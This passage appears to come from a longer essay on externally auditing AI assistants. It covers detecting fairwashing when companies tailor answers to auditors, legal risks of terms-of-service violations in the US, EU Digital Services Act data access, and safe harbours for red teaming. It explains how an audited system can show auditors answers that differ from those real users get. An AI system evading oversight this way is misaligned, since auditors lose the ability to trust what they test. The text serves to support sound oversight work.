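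Companies have given researchers data that did not match other evidence. Researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta supplied to the Social Science One project. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, others found large discrepancies between the data from TikTok's official API and what its public interface showed. Either case could have been an ordinary mistake rather than an attempt to mislead.

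Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always pass a fairness audit that relies on its own answers, if it knows which answers the auditor would find believable. The auditor passes the company if its answers, taken together, are both fair and believable given what she knows about the task. Some set of answers must meet both conditions, since otherwise she would know that the company was unfair before asking anything. The company can therefore give her such a set and look fair and honest, whatever it tells its ordinary users.

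The auditor therefore needs to know something that the company doesn't. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested how much a private set of cases with known correct answers helps, using simulated audits with US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. A company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. They then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 private cases and measured how large a gap the company could still hide. It shrank to zero in only one of the four settings, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. That task is easy enough that good models mostly agree, so unusual answers stand out. Advice about a parking fine has no single correct answer, so an auditor of an AI assistant should expect that the company could still hide some gap.

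A second source of answers can help more. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, have the auditor compare the official audit channel with a source that the company can't adjust for her benefit, such as the ordinary user interface. Two sources never match perfectly, so she has to know how often they would disagree if the company were honest. If that share is q, and the company changes a share γ of its answers in the audit channel, the expected share of mismatches is

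γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

In the paper's experiment, q, the mismatch rate expected from an honest company, was 5.8 percent. An honest company would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, while one that changed a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. The paper reports a 70 percent chance of detecting manipulation with that many checks in an audit of 750 queries. The auditor has to estimate q from independent data, because a company that supplied q itself could inflate it to make any number of mismatches look normal.

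With an assistant, q could be large, because answers can differ for innocent reasons between the website and the API, and even between two requests from the same user. The answers real users receive are probably the best second source. If they differ from those given to carefully matched synthetic accounts by more than chance would explain, either the synthetic accounts are unrealistic or the company is treating them differently. The auditor may not be able to tell which, but in either case she should not publish the synthetic results as an estimate for real users.

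Academic audits are less exposed to this problem than official ones if they are unannounced and use ordinary accounts. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), auditors said that investigators distrusted APIs because companies controlled them. Companies often left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which version of a model was running. Access could also become unaffordable, and one auditor complained of the "astronomical" prices Twitter had begun to charge.

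### Breaking the terms of service in the United States

An auditor who uses ordinary accounts without permission usually breaks the platform's terms. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues expected the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make this a serious problem. The Act makes it a crime to get information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, with up to a year in prison for a basic first offence. In 2016, Sandvig, three other professors and a media company sued the US government over the law. Two of the professors, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to see whether race or gender affected the rankings, but the websites' terms banned fake accounts.

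Neither of the two main rulings gave researchers permission to break terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* in 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided only that the plaintiffs could sue and could proceed with one claim, that applying the law to Wilson and Mislove's research would violate their freedom of speech. The court likened their method to paired testing for housing and jobs. It also said that the First Amendment does not protect people who get past a technical barrier by stealing a password or breaching a site's security.

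In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the same court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because the planned research was therefore not criminal, the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free-speech question. MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020) quotes two of the judge's reasons: website terms don't give people adequate notice of what could send them to prison, and treating every violation as a crime would raise the problem of private companies defining crimes.

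Morosini and colleagues overstate both rulings when they write in a footnote that a 2018 decision "allowed" researchers to violate terms of service. The 2020 decision also doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* notes. But later developments are consistent with it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in a case about a police officer who misused a database. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites against their terms was not enough, on its own, to warrant federal charges. A later administration could change this because it is a policy, not a law.

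A careful auditor is therefore unlikely to face criminal charges, but could still be sued. DisputeSoft points out that the 2020 ruling left website owners free to sue people who break their terms. In 2022 a federal court in California found that the data company hiQ had breached its contract with LinkedIn through scraping and fake profiles. A court might treat a university differently because hiQ was running a business on the data, but the terms don't usually make an exception for research.

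A company can also close the auditors' accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political ads. Volunteers had installed the team's browser extension, which copied the ads they saw. Facebook said the extension collected data without authorisation, and cited its privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order. An official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest. The researchers still lost their accounts and their access to Facebook's ad archive.

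Closed accounts are also a statistical problem in an audit of an assistant. If the company's fraud checks remove more accounts with one profile than with the other, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The auditor should report closures by group and treat a large imbalance as a finding that needs its own explanation.

The assistants' terms of service largely rule out a program that runs 80 accounts. OpenAI's terms for individual users have banned extracting output automatically. Anthropic's have banned access by bots or scripts, except through an API key or with its permission. An auditor can follow such rules by using the API, but then she isn't testing the finished product. Recruiting users to type in the questions themselves avoids the ban on automation.

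### A right to data in the European Union

US law mostly determines what can happen to researchers who collect data without permission. The EU's Digital Services Act also gives some researchers a right to data. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The announcement names no other AI assistant. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet rely on these duties.

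It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, and that most use of ChatGPT doesn't involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. If it doesn't, an auditor might have a right to data on how ChatGPT picks news sources but not on how it gives career advice.

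Article 40 of the Act provides two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and passes the request to the company. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge whether the company's measures against them are adequate. Detailed rules for this route, which took effect in October 2025, give examples of what researchers can request, including data used to personalise recommendations, data on ad targeting and the results of companies' own experiments on users. A black-box audit can't produce this kind of evidence. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, is using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites.

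Article 40(12) gives researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, without requiring them to be vetted. This works well for posts on X. It may be of little use for ChatGPT, because each answer appears only in one person's account, and it is doubtful that a personalised answer counts as public. Neither this route nor the one for vetted researchers expressly allows them to create synthetic accounts.

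The Act also requires OpenAI to publish a searchable repository of the ads it shows in the EU. Under Article 39, the repository has to include each ad's content, who paid for it, the main criteria used to target or exclude people, and how many people it reached in each country. An auditor could use it to check whether her synthetic accounts had missed a type of advertiser. But the repository doesn't have to break down the people reached by gender, race or income, so she could not use it to repeat the paired-ads audits of Facebook. With that breakdown, outsiders could look for a skewed audience without buying ads.

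The Commission has enforced these duties at least once, in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its ad repository and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Among other things, it objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. In the Commission's view, then, a company can't use its terms to override the right in Article 40(12). In October 2025, it had reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome. The fine on X was fairly mild compared with the maximum, which is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

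### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Someone independent of the company would help decide who qualifies for the technical protection.

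Researchers need protection from account closures as well as lawsuits, because a researcher cannot finish a study if the company closes all her accounts in the second week. The company also should not be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes.

AI companies have only partly adopted the proposal. Software companies have long made promises of this kind to people who look for security flaws, and the AI companies' versions mostly had the same purpose when Longpre and colleagues wrote. OpenAI widened its version to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. It is uncertain whether that covers an audit of how ads vary by income, because the auditors would be looking for neither a security flaw nor a dangerous answer, and they would need fake accounts that behave like ordinary customers.

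A technical safe harbour could also make it easier for a company to treat study accounts more carefully than others, if it has a list of the protected ones. A university or regulator could hold the list instead, and reveal that an account belongs to a study only if the company tries to close it. The company would then learn about some accounts during the experiment, but not about all of them in advance.

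### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. Cambridge Analytica's political profiling used data from an academic's Facebook app, which had collected information about tens of millions of people, most of whom had never installed it. A vetted researcher given an AI assistant's memories of real users could leak them by accident, and removing names may not make the users anonymous.

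Synthetic accounts largely avoid collecting personal data about people who haven't agreed to it. Browser extensions can collect such data even when the volunteers using them have agreed, because a page can show information about the volunteers' friends. An outright ban on either method is hard to justify. For extensions, the company could instead ask to inspect the code and check what it collects.

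Security is a more serious concern when auditors want to see the model. A stolen copy of the weights could help a competitor or someone who wants to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can test a model without taking a copy, either through a restricted interface or on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under professional rules and contracts.

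These precedents show that confidential inspection is possible, but it may not be easy here. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit, since some internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A regulator could probably afford visits, but many of the academic teams that audit ads could not.

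Under EU law, a company that receives a request under Article 40(4) has 15 days to ask for changes if the data would create a significant security risk or expose confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide what the researchers need. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that regulators reject alternatives that would make the research useless. A black-box test is the least likely to expose trade secrets, because the auditor sees only what any customer could see.

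For profiling, a narrower kind of inside access would avoid most of these objections. After an experiment, the auditor could give the company a list of her synthetic accounts and ask for everything it had stored or inferred about them, along with a log of which facts it had passed to the model for each answer. Neither real people's data nor the model's weights would leave the company. Because she would reveal the accounts only after collecting all the answers, the company could not use the list to change the answers. It could still hand over incomplete records, and she could not check them directly. But she would know which facts she had planted and how the answers had differed, so records that failed to account for either would give a regulator a specific reason to investigate further.
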